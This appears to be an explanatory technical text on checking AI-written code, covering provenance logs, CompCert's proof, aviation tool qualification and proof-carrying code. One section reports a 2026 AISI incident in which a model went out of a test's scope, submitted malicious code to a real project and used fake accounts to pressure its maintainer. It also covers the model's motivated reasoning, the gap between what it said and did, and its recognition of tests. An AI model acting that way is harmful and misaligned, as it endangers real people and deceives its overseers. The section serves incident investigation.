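| Prompt | What the user asked for | Whether this prompt led to this code, and whether the code does what it asks |
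| Model version and settings | Which programs to recheck if a model turns out to have a fault | Whether the provider really ran that version |
| Session log | What the agent read, which commands it ran and what it changed, in order | Why the model made those choices |

The records are more useful if they refer to one another. If a session log begins with the prompt and ends with the hash of the committed code, an auditor can follow each step from one to the other and look for changes that appear in the code but not in the log. Without these links, a developer could pair any prompt with any program.

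A developer could also write all four records after the fact. A signature with an independent timestamp or an append-only log of the kind Hatta proposes rules out later changes, but neither prevents false entries. An auditor can trust a log more if the agent's software writes it automatically to a server the developer doesn't control.

Hatta recounts a dispute in which such a log might matter a great deal. Dan Blanchard maintains chardet, a Python library that detects a text file's character encoding. In March 2026 he released a new version under a more permissive licence. A coding agent had rewritten the library in about five working days, and a comparison tool found less than 1.3% structural overlap with earlier versions. The original author, Mark Pilgrim, objected that Blanchard had worked with the old code for a decade and couldn't claim an independent rewrite. A session log could show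 whether the agent opened the old files, but not what Blanchard remembered of them or what the model had learned from them in training.

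## Re-running an AI agent to explain an incident

A session log records what an agent did, but not why the model made its choices or whether it would make them again. To find out, an investigator can restart the agent from a point in the log and watch what it does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this more than two thousand times after one of its own tests went wrong. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces the findings.

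### The July incident

In late July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well models could break into computers. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the usual safety filters. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, a model Anthropic offers only by invitation, went beyond the test's scope and affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test, then used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

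Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). It rated the case about as serious as an earlier one in which the same model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

An obvious explanation for the attack was that Mythos 5 believed its targets weren't real people. During the run, it called them "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. If it attacked because of this belief, correct information should have stopped it. The transcript can't show whether it would have, because it records only what the model did with the information it had.

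### Exact and statistical replay

An exact replay reproduces one transcript token by token, which requires bit-identical inference and the saved tool results. Because it repeats a single run, it doesn't show how often the model would do the same thing.

Exact replay also fails once the investigator changes anything, because the agent soon issues a command that it never issued in the original run, and the log has no result for it.

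A statistical replay runs the model many times from a recorded point, with new random draws each time, to estimate how often a behaviour occurs. None of the runs has to match the original. If the investigator changes one thing and the rate changes too, that thing probably mattered. This method works with closed models that don't let users set a seed, and it was the kind of replay AISI needed.

### How AISI set up its replays

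*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. When an agent's transcript grows too long for the model's input, the software usually has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. The researchers produced such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. A model that resumes from a summary has only the information in it, so the researchers could change that information by editing a few pages of text.

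They kept the task instructions and most of the summary the same, including the model's plan of attack. They varied the number of clarifications from 0 to 16, in steps of two. Some clarifications indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the exercise, and others that the model was on the real internet. They ran each of ten models 25 times at each of the nine levels, which made 225 runs per model and 2,250 in total.

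None of these runs connected to the internet. Another model, Claude Opus 5, simulated the result of each command, using the original transcripts where they contained the information. Opus 5 also judged whether each run continued the attack, counting preparation for an attack as continuing, so the rates depend on its judgement. Even the runs without clarifications differed from the original, because the researchers had replaced misleading words such as "personas" throughout.

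### Telling the model that the target was real

Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with sixteen clarifications, so the extra information did not lower the observed rate. Twenty-five runs are too few to rule out a small effect. If the true rate had dropped to 88%, the model would still have attacked in all 25 runs about 4% of the time. But if a simple misunderstanding had caused the attack, the rate should have dropped well below 88%.

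The researchers also stopped at the same point and asked the model about its situation. Once the summary contained about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked when it resumed the task. An investigator who had only interviewed the model would have concluded that the clarifications were enough to stop it.

An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the sixteen clarifications, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%). The true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 31%, but chance can't explain a drop from 25 attacks to 3. Järviniemi and colleagues still find the three attacks concerning, though they note that such an instruction would appear more often in a prompt than in a summary. The summary also still listed steps from the old plan,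 so the model had conflicting guidance.

The researchers attribute this to "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. When they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument like this one, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that training rewarded this habit, but they call their evidence indirect because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

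The 100% rate applies only to a model that has already planned an attack and is about to carry it out, so it is not the chance that Mythos 5 attacks a stranger during a security test. When runs started from the beginning of the task, Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of 43, or 21%, and those nine included less serious actions.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that one run doesn't show it is 1 − p, and the chance that none of n runs does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

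1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent shows a behaviour in 2% of runs, an investigator needs 149 runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing it. The chance of missing it in n independent runs is 0.98ⁿ, which falls to 0.05 when n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3.

| Rate of the behaviour | Chance of seeing it in 25 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% | 5 |
| 10% | 93% | 29 |
| 2% | 40% | 149 |
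| 1% | 22% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

An investigator who replays an incident once or twice and sees nothing unusual has learned very little. A behaviour that occurs in 2% of runs would have had a 42% chance of not appearing in any of AISI's original 43 runs of Mythos 5. Rare behaviours still matter after a model's release, because one that occurs in 0.1% of tasks will occur about ten times in 10,000 tasks.

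The formula gives the number of runs needed to see a behaviour at least once. Measuring how often it occurs takes more runs, as the wide range around 3 out of 25 shows.

### Newer models

The researchers ran the same replays on other models. In their main comparison of seven models, only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The other six often continued it after clarifications that also led them to say, when asked, that real people would be harmed. The wording of the question affected this result. When the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

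One incident might be a peculiar case, so AISI also built a wider test of 100 simulated scenarios. In each, a model had a security challenge with a permitted target and a summary of earlier attempts that had failed. The researchers counted how often it tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
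| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The formula gives a model with a true rate of 1% only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent runs without an attack. But Opus 5.5's runs were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and attempts at the same scenario tend to resemble each other. Repeating these scenarios more times would not reveal an attack that only a different kind of scenario provokes.

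The zeros also have different explanations. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited harm or scope. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low, because the model ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

### When a model recognizes the replay

If a model suspects that a replay is a test, it may behave differently, which would make the replay a poor guide to the original incident. The measured rate of attacks could be too high, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack expecting no harm, or too low, because a model that thinks somebody is testing its conduct may behave especially well.

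The researchers checked for both by reading the models' reasoning. In replays of the incident, Mythos 5 considered whether its tool results were simulated in only 9% of runs. In the wider test, it considered whether it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of its conduct, in 2%. But when the researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers. A model may suspect something without mentioning it in its reasoning, and Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify what a model writes about itself.

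In 89% of runs in the wider test, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the incident.

They also argue that bad behaviour counts as evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 wrongly described real people as simulated while it was attacking them, so a model's belief that nothing is real does not protect those people. The argument is persuasive for Mythos 5, because the original attack happened on the real internet and the replays were needed only to explain it. It is less persuasive for GPT-6 Astra, whose suspicions about the wider test were correct.

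The argument doesn't help with good behaviour. Anthropic's newer models recognized the wider test as an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, and attacked much less. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they knew they were being tested. The published rates fit both explanations. Telling them apart would require replays that the newer models can't distinguish from real work. AISI says it is trying to make its simulations more realistic.

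### What an investigator must have kept

The model version matters most. Mythos 5.1, the successor to the model involved in the July attack, tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs in the wider test. An investigator who had only Mythos 5.1 might have dismissed the attack as a fluke. Once a provider retires a model, even a statistical replay may be impossible.

The saved prompts have to include any summaries the agent wrote for itself. The word "personas" was in one of those summaries, which users normally never see.

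Even an inexact replay needs the original tool outputs. AISI's simulator could give realistic answers about the maintainer's project because the original transcripts contained what Mythos 5 had found there. Without them, Opus 5 would have had to invent the project, and the replay would have tested a different situation.

Reproducing the environment's state includes reproducing its mistakes. XenoSpectrum reports that some of AISI's challenges prohibited access to the network needed for the intended solution, and that Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in seven of ten runs with such instructions. A reconstruction that corrected this error would remove one of the pressures on the model.

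Investigators also need the model's full reasoning, which providers often replace with a summary. When AISI ran replays with summarized reasoning, 15% to 45% of the transcripts, depending on the model, contained a refusal to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues think the refusals came from a separate model that writes the summaries. The transcript of the original incident also contained a refusal, and a reader who had only that version might have believed Mythos 5 had objected to its own attack.

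Finally, investigators have to know which runs to examine. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour. When Anthropic investigated its own incidents, its first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of runs that also had internet access, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company found those runs in August while collecting records for an outside investigator, and they contained a fourth break-in, from January.

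## CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness

AISI's replays could only estimate how often Mythos 5 would attack, because no number of runs can establish what the next one will do. For some programs, people can prove something about every run. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler, have proved that whenever it compiles a program, the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies.

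Xavier Leroy, of the French research institute Inria, and several colleagues first released CompCert in March 2008. The German company AbsInt has sold and supported it since 2014. According to CompCert's manual, its developers intend it for software on which lives or missions depend. It compiles almost all of standard C for PowerPC, ARM, x86 and RISC-V processors.

On a 64-bit ARM processor, CompCert's output runs about twice as fast as unoptimized output from GCC, the compiler most Linux systems use, and about 10% slower than GCC's output at its first optimization level. AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation* reports that CompCert's output is 20% slower than GCC's at the third level on typical embedded processors. CompCert doesn't optimize loops yet, so it does worse on matrix calculations. Some users still gain speed by switching. The engine manufacturer MTU Friedrichshafen calculated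 in 2018 that its worst-case processor load was about 28% lower with CompCert than with its conventional compiler.

### The theorem

Let S be the source program and T the compiled one. Let Beh(P) be the set of behaviours that program P can have under the semantics of its language. If the compiler turns S into T without reporting an error, and S has no undefined behaviour, then

Beh(T) ⊆ Beh(S)

Under the theorem, every behaviour of the compiled program is one the source allows. Behaviour here means what an outsider could observe, including the program's inputs and outputs in order, its accesses to volatile variables (which C programs use to communicate with hardware such as sensors), and whether and how it ends. It doesn't include running time or memory use, so a compiled program could satisfy the theorem and still miss a deadline or run out of memory.

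The condition about undefined behaviour matters for the largest-number program, which might look like this in C:

```c
int largest(int *list, int n) {
    int best = list[0];
    for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
        if (list[i] > best) best = list[i];
    return best;
}
```

If the list is empty, `list[0]` reads memory beyond its end, and C doesn't define what happens next. The full version of CompCert's theorem covers this case by requiring that the behaviour of the compiled program, T, "improves on" one of the behaviours of the source program, S. T has to match S up to the bad read, and after that it may do anything.

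The theorem also allows the compiler to stop without producing code. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, so the proof alone doesn't show that CompCert is useful.

If a developer proves that the source program S meets a specification, the theorem implies that the binary T meets it too. Let Σ be the set of behaviours that the specification accepts. The developer proves that Beh(S) ⊆ Σ, and the theorem gives Beh(T) ⊆ Beh(S), so Beh(T) ⊆ Σ. With an ordinary compiler, a bug could make the binary violate the specification even if the developer had proved the source correct.

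### Several correct outputs

The theorem has a subset sign where one might expect an equals sign, because C often allows more than one behaviour. Take this program:

```c
#include <stdio.h>

int a(void) { printf("A"); return 1; }
int b(void) { printf("B"); return 2; }

int main(void) { return a() + b(); }
```

C doesn't specify whether this program runs `a()` or `b()` first, so the program may print AB or BA. It returns 3 either way. Two correct compilers may therefore produce binaries that behave differently, one printing AB and the other BA, and both binaries are correct translations of the same source.

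*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) counts 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour like this in the 1999 C standard. The theorem doesn't require the compiler to choose consistently, so a compiler that picked AB or BA at random on each compilation would satisfy it every time.

A programmer who needs AB has to write source code that allows only AB, for instance by storing the result of `a()` in a variable before calling `b()`. If the specification requires AB and the programmer keeps the original line, the proof about the source will fail, since Beh(S) includes BA.

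### Proving one pass at a time

CompCert translates C into assembly code, a readable form of machine code, in 15 passes. Each pass makes one kind of change, and the program goes through eight intermediate languages along the way. The developers proved separately that each pass preserves the program's behaviour and then combined the 15 proofs.

Suppose a program contains these two lines, in which both variables are unsigned 32-bit integers:

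```c
x = read_sensor();
y = 2 * x;
```

A pass might replace the multiplication with a shift, which processors often do faster. A shift moves every binary digit one place to the left, and this doubles a number in the same way that adding a zero multiplies a decimal number by ten. To prove that the pass is correct, the developers would:

1. Define when a state of the old program matches a state of the new one. Here, both programs must be about to run the same line, and each variable must have the same value in both.
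2. Show that the two programs start in matching states.
3. Show that whenever the states match and the old program takes a step, the new program can take one or more steps that have the same inputs and outputs and end in a matching state.

If the sensor gives 21, both programs store 21 in `x` after the first line. The old program then multiplies and gets 42. The new one shifts binary 10101 left to 101010, which is also 42. If doubling makes a number too large for 32 bits, both programs drop the same top bit. The proof has to cover every possible value and every program in which the pass might make this change.

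Since each step preserves the match, the programs match throughout a run of any length. This technique is called a forward simulation. The proof gets harder when a pass deletes code, because the old program then takes a step while the new one takes none. The proof has to show that this can't go on forever. Otherwise, an endless loop in the source could become a program that stops.

The proof would fill hundreds of pages on paper, and CompCert's manual says no mathematician would be willing to check them. The developers wrote the proof in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, which checks every step automatically.

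### How determinism reverses the direction

A forward simulation shows that the compiled program T can do whatever the source program S does, or Beh(S) ⊆ Beh(T). The theorem requires the reverse inclusion, Beh(T) ⊆ Beh(S). Without it, T might sometimes do something S never does, such as send a password to a stranger.

Proving the needed direction, from machine code back to C, is awkward to do step by step because one step in C may become five machine instructions. After the third instruction, the machine's state doesn't correspond to any state of the C program. It's easier to start from a whole C step and follow its instructions to the end.

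CompCert's developers can do that because assembly code is deterministic. Given the same inputs, the compiled program T has exactly one behaviour, t. The source program S has at least one behaviour, s, and the forward simulation shows that s is also a behaviour of T. Since T has only one behaviour, s and t must be the same, and S therefore allows everything T does.

This argument would fail for the program that prints AB or BA, because its source has two behaviours and no deterministic binary can have both. CompCert's developers therefore first fix one order of evaluation and prove directly that C allows it. After that, the source has a single behaviour for given inputs, and the forward simulations work.

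The proof relies on the determinism of the compiled program, whereas Debian relies on the determinism of the compiler.

### Checking an allocator instead of proving it

One of CompCert's passes decides which register will hold each variable. A processor has few registers, so variables have to share them, and finding a good arrangement takes complicated heuristics that would be hard to prove correct. In June 2013, CompCert's developers introduced a register allocator "based on a posteriori validation", according to the release notes. A separate checker examines each arrangement the allocator produces. The developers proved the checker correct, so they didn't have to prove anything about the allocator.

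Suppose the allocator puts both `x` and `y` from the sensor program in register 3. The checker can work backwards from the end, tracking what the register has to hold:

1. The program needs `y` afterwards, so register 3 must hold `y` after the second line.
2. The second line reads register 3, doubles the value and puts the result back. Register 3 must therefore hold `x` before this line.
3. The first line puts the sensor reading into register 3, and that reading is `x`. Nothing is left to satisfy, so the checker accepts.

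Now suppose the program has a third line, `z = x + y`. This line needs both `x` and `y`, but they share register 3, and the second line has already overwritten `x`. The checker rejects the arrangement and compilation stops with an error. The theorem still holds, since it applies only to programs that CompCert compiles successfully.

A faulty allocator can therefore waste a developer's time but can't produce a wrong program. The same would be true if it chose registers at random, or if a language model proposed them. Axon, a compiler that a coding agent wrote, requires certificates for every optimization.

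### Testing compilers with random programs

Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other C compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the values of its variables. A script compiles the program with several compilers, runs the binaries and compares the checksums. If one binary prints a different checksum from the others, its compiler almost certainly has a bug.

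This works only if each test program has a single correct result. Otherwise two correct compilers could disagree, as they might over AB and BA. Csmith therefore has to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, and either avoid all 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour or make the result independent of them. For example, it tracks which variables each expression reads and writes, and throws away new code if the order of evaluation could change the result. Valentin and colleagues' lower bound on a model's errors also depends on there being a single correct result.

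In three years the researchers reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The version of GCC shipped with one Ubuntu release miscompiled a function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true. In GCC and LLVM, another widely used compiler, 23 of the bugs appeared even with optimization turned off.

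Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a test program. They suggest this is because most compiler bugs are in passes that work on an internal version of the program, and these versions differ a lot between compilers. But when coding agents from different companies wrote Ron and colleagues' missile-defence program, their versions often failed on the same inputs. Comparing outputs is therefore a better test of compilers than of AI-written programs, because different agents may misread the task in the same way.

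CompCert did have bugs. The researchers' first example of wrong code came from this function:

```c
int bar(unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression in brackets is 0 or 1, and −1 is smaller than both, so the function should always return 1. CompCert's version for PowerPC processors returned 0 because it compared the numbers as if neither could be negative. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, the part that reads and simplifies C code. The proof didn't cover the front end at the time, and Leroy responded to the bugs by extending the proof to part of it.

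Two more bugs came from a gap in the formal rules for PowerPC code. An instruction that reserves memory stores the amount in a 16-bit field, whose minimum value is −32,768. CompCert generated this instruction with the value −44,432. The proof didn't rule this out because the developers had left the limit out of the rules, assuming the assembler would catch such values. The assembler did catch them, so these bugs produced no wrong binaries.

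The researchers found no faults in CompCert's middle end, where most optimization takes place and where every other compiler had bugs. By early 2011, they could no longer find wrong code from the development version, despite about six years of processor time spent searching. This is strong evidence that the proof prevented the kind of bug it covers. The evidence is limited to the kinds of program that Csmith generated, which at the time had no text strings, decimal numbers or recursive functions.

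### What the proof leaves to trust

CompCert's developers have proved about 90% of the compiler's algorithms correct, including all the optimizations. The rest is part of the trusted base, along with the rules and tools that the proof depends on.

| Trusted part | What could go wrong | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessor, which inserts other files and expands abbreviations | It changes the program before CompCert reads it | Developers can read its output |
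| Unproved steps in the front end | They misread the C code, as in the `bar` function | The parser has had a proof since 2014 |
| Formal rules for C and for each processor | A rule is wrong or missing, like the 16-bit limit | Comparison with other compilers |
| Assembler and linker, which produce the final binary | They encode an instruction wrongly | AbsInt's tool Valex compares the binary with CompCert's assembly code |
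| C libraries | They have bugs of their own | Ordinary testing |
| Rocq | It accepts an invalid proof | A separate checker can go through the whole proof again |
| The tools that build CompCert itself | They produce a faulty copy of CompCert | Building it again with other tools |

Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, writes on his blog that confidence in CompCert depends on whether the formal rules describe C and the x86 processor correctly, which the proof can't establish. Small bugs have also continued to turn up in the unproved parts, and a July 2023 release fixed several in the front end.

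Thompson's attack applies to the last row. CompCert's developers use Rocq to translate most of the compiler into OCaml, another programming language, and then compile the result. If an attacker had compromised the OCaml compiler, CompCert's binary could contain a backdoor even though the proof about its source remained valid. Finding the backdoor would require an independent build and a comparison of hashes, so a proved compiler still benefits from the kind of check Debian does.

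### Deterministic tools in aviation

Long before coding models existed, aviation regulators had to decide whether to trust tools whose output varies. DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software, requires developers to verify their work at each stage. If a tool replaces one of those checks and nobody verifies its output in another way, the developer has to qualify the tool by showing the regulator that it gives at least as much confidence as the check it replaces.

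Under DO-178B, "only deterministic tools may be qualified". *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook* (Kornecki, 2007) quotes the standard's definition of these as tools that "produce the same output for the same input data" when run in the same environment.

Compilers are usually exempt from this requirement because developers verify the compiled program. Under DO-178B, a compiler is acceptable for a product once that product has passed all its verification. By the same reasoning, a coding model wouldn't have to be deterministic if people verified everything it wrote. The requirement would apply if a company wanted to skip some of that verification because it trusted the model.

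The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thought people read the definition too strictly. Its *Order 8110.49* (2003) allowed a tool to count as deterministic even if its output varied, provided the developer could show that every possible output was correct. The FAA's example was a diagram editor whose output depends on the order of entries in hidden tables. The user can't control that order, but it doesn't change the diagram's meaning.

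The wider reading did not apply to tools that affect the final binary on the aircraft. Those tools had to produce exactly the same output every time. Vando's compiler that picks registers at random would have failed this requirement, even with a proof like CompCert's. The requirement is stricter than necessary for correctness, but it helps an investigator trace the software on a particular aircraft back to its source.

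The FAA has since withdrawn this guidance, and its *Order 8110.49A* deleted the chapter that contained it. Newer projects follow DO-178C and a separate standard for tools, DO-330, both from December 2011. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that DO-330 has five levels of qualification. The level depends on how critical the software is and on whether the tool could insert an error or only fail to detect one.

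DO-330 still addresses determinism. FAS's *DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020), a paper from a user group for the aviation standards, lists what applicants should provide even at the lowest tool qualification level. The list includes any additional considerations that could affect qualification, such as how applicants will ensure that the tool is deterministic. The paper doesn't specify whether the strict or the wide reading applies. DO-178B's wording also remains in use, because FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) lets companies with established DO-178B processes keep them for some new projects.

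### CompCert on an aircraft

In March 2026, CompCert's developers announced that the compiler had been qualified for a new computer on the ATR 42 and ATR 72, two regional airliners. AbsInt did the work with guidance from Airbus. CompCert had met nuclear-industry standards in 2017, but this was the first time developers of critical aircraft software could claim credit towards certification for using a particular compiler.

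The credit lets developers skip some tests. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* gives the example of a team that has formally verified its source code. The team would normally also test the binary to show that it meets the detailed requirements and copes with abnormal conditions. With CompCert, the proof about the source can replace some of these tests because, as in the argument with Σ, the compiler preserves the properties the team has proved.

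Few companies had tried to qualify tools of this kind when Kornecki surveyed the industry. Verifying a tool's output usually cost much less than qualifying the tool, and each qualification applied to only one aircraft system. Vendors also rarely wanted to disclose how their tools worked. CompCert's developers call the ATR qualification "a huge effort", even though they had already proved most of the compiler correct and published its source code. A company that wanted to qualify a closed language model would have no such proof and no published source code.

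### What would carry over to AI-written code

CompCert's developers proved the compiler correct once, and the proof covers every program it compiles. If such a proof existed for a coding model, reviewers would not have to check the model's programs individually, however much they varied.

But the theorem compares the behaviour of the output with Beh(S), the set of behaviours that the source allows. A prompt has no semantics, so it doesn't define such a set, and the theorem can't be stated. It could be stated if the model's input were a program in a language with semantics, such as C code to translate into assembly. Somebody would then have to prove a theorem about the model's weights, which nobody wrote or can read. CompCert's developers could prove their passes correct because they had written each one and knew why it should work.

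The way CompCert's register allocator is verified is a more promising pattern for language models. Its developers proved that a checker rejects the allocator's bad answers, but not that the allocator always gives a good one. This approach requires a precise condition for the checker to test, but no knowledge of how the allocator works.

A perfect translation preserves the mistakes in the source. Suppose a model writes the C version of the largest-number program with `int best = 0;` and starts the loop at the first element. For the list −3, −7, the program returns 0, which isn't in the list. CompCert will produce a binary that also returns 0.

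A team could still use CompCert when a model writes the code. A verification tool would prove that the model's C code meets a specification, and CompCert would preserve that guarantee in the binary. This makes sense for a flight computer, where the team has already removed most other sources of error. According to CompCert's manual, the bugs that compilers introduce in everyday software are negligible compared with those already in the source. Most teams that use coding models will therefore gain more from checking the source code than from replacing their compiler.

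## Proof-carrying code

CompCert's theorem is about a compiler, so it helps only people who know that CompCert produced their binary. An older scheme works even for people who don't know where a binary came from. The sender attaches a proof that the program is safe, and the receiver checks the proof before running the program. Necula and Lee called this proof-carrying code in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996).

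The receiver in their experiments was an operating system's kernel, which has access to all of a computer's memory. Some applications run faster if they can put their own small programs inside the kernel, but a faulty or malicious program there can take over the whole machine. The kernel could check every memory access while the program runs, but this slows the program down. It could also require a digital signature, but the software that SolarWinds' customers received had a valid signature and still contained a backdoor.

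### The protocol

The receiver first writes a safety policy, which has three parts. The precondition lists what the receiver guarantees when it starts the program, such as where the data is. A set of rules turns any program into a verification condition, a logical formula that is true only if the program obeys the policy. The third part lists the axioms and rules of inference that a proof may use. The exchange then works like this:

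1. The receiver publishes the policy.
2. The sender compiles a program, computes its verification condition and proves it.
3. The sender delivers the machine code and the proof together.
4. The receiver computes the verification condition again from the code that arrived, and checks that the proof establishes exactly this formula.
5. If the check succeeds, the receiver runs the program as often as it likes, with no further checks.

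One example is a program that reads one element of an array. The kernel supplies an array `a` of n elements and an index k, and lets the program read elements 0 to n − 1. All the numbers are unsigned, so k can't be negative.

```
1  if k >= n, go to 4
2  x = a[k]
3  return x
4  return 0
```

The precondition is "for every i, if i < n then readable(i)". The kernel computes the verification condition from the last line to the first:

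| Line | Rule | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Returning is always safe | true |
| 3 | Returning is always safe | true |
| 2 | A read needs a readable element, and the next line's condition must hold | readable(k) |
| 1 | The condition of whichever line comes next must hold | if k < n then readable(k) |

The sender therefore has to prove that, for every n and k, the precondition implies "if k < n then readable(k)". Replacing i with k in the precondition gives exactly this statement, which completes the proof.

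A real policy is about memory addresses and has to account for arithmetic that wraps around at 2⁶⁴. If the code has a loop, the sender also has to supply an invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass. The receiver's condition then requires a proof that the invariant holds at first, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies that every read in the loop is safe.

Necula and Lee use a theorem about an imaginary processor to justify running the code without run-time checks. The imaginary processor behaves like the real one, except that it gets stuck whenever a program would break the policy. They prove that a program with a valid proof never gets stuck, so the real processor, which checks nothing, will run that program exactly as the imaginary one would.

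### Changing the code or the proof

Suppose an attacker intercepts the array program and deletes line 1. The kernel computes the condition from the altered code and gets readable(k) for every k. The old proof doesn't establish that, and no valid proof could, because the policy doesn't make element n readable. Changing `>=` to `>` in line 1 also fails, because the program would then read element n when k equals n.

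If the attacker alters the proof instead, the checker finds either an invalid step or a proof of the wrong formula. An attacker could replace both the program and the proof, but a valid new proof would show that the new program is safe too.

The proof check detects only changes that could break the policy. If line 4 returns 7 instead of 0, the program still reads only what it is allowed to read. The verification condition stays the same, so the old proof is still valid and the kernel accepts the program. A Debian rebuild would have caught this change.

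A failed check doesn't show that a change was harmful. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) describes an experiment that reorganized programs while keeping their proofs fixed. One reference proof failed after some code moved into a helper function, although a model's proof of the same program still passed. In such a case, the receiver has to reject the program and the sender has to repair the proof.

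### Four packet filters

Necula and Lee tested the scheme on packet filters, small programs that check each packet of data arriving from a network and determine whether to pass it to an application. A busy machine runs them thousands of times a second. The policy let a filter read the packet and 16 bytes of scratch memory, and write only to the scratch memory. It also banned backward jumps, so no filter could loop forever.

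They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language for the DEC Alpha, a fast processor at the time. A simple theorem prover, which they called a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to prove each filter safe when it ran without a programmer's help. Sometimes it got stuck until a programmer added another fact about arithmetic to it.

| Filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof, in bytes | Time to check the proof |
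|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 ms |
| IP and ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. The checker was about five pages of C, and Necula and Lee expected that programmers who didn't trust it could easily write their own.

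They then ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a university network and compared them with three other ways of protecting a kernel. The last column gives the number of packets after which the TCP filter had saved enough time to offset the time spent checking its proof. The Modula-3 ratio comes from Necula's 1997 follow-up, *Proof-Carrying Code*.

| Alternative | How it protects the kernel | Speed advantage of proof-carrying filters | Packets to break even |
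|---|---|---|---|
| BSD Packet Filter | An interpreter checks each access as the filter runs | About 10 times as fast | 1,200 |
| Modula-3 | Programmers use a safe language and a trusted compiler | About twice as fast | 10,500 |
| Software fault isolation | A tool inserts extra instructions that confine memory accesses | About 25% faster | 28,000 |

The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets took less than half a minute. The tenfold advantage over the BSD Packet Filter comes mostly from running machine code instead of an interpreter, and a compiler could have removed much of it. The comparison with software fault isolation is fairer, because both sets of filters started from the same assembly code. It suggests that run-time checks made the filters about a quarter slower, which is a modest slowdown for a method that needs no proofs. But with proofs, a policy can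 cover more than memory, for example by requiring a program to release every lock it takes.

### Why the sender doesn't matter

The receiver needs only the code and the proof from the sender, and it checks both. A model could write a different filter on every request, with no recorded seed, and the kernel would check each one the same way. The model could even produce the proof by guessing at random. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025), which used GPT-4.1 to write proofs for the Rocq proof assistant, points out that a model's wrong proof fails the check, so the only loss is the time spent on it.

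The sender's honesty doesn't matter either, because lying about the program doesn't change the formula that the receiver computes. A sender can still waste the receiver's time with an enormous proof, so a checker needs limits on time and memory. An auditor who wants to confirm the result later needs the policy, the code and the proof, but not the model.

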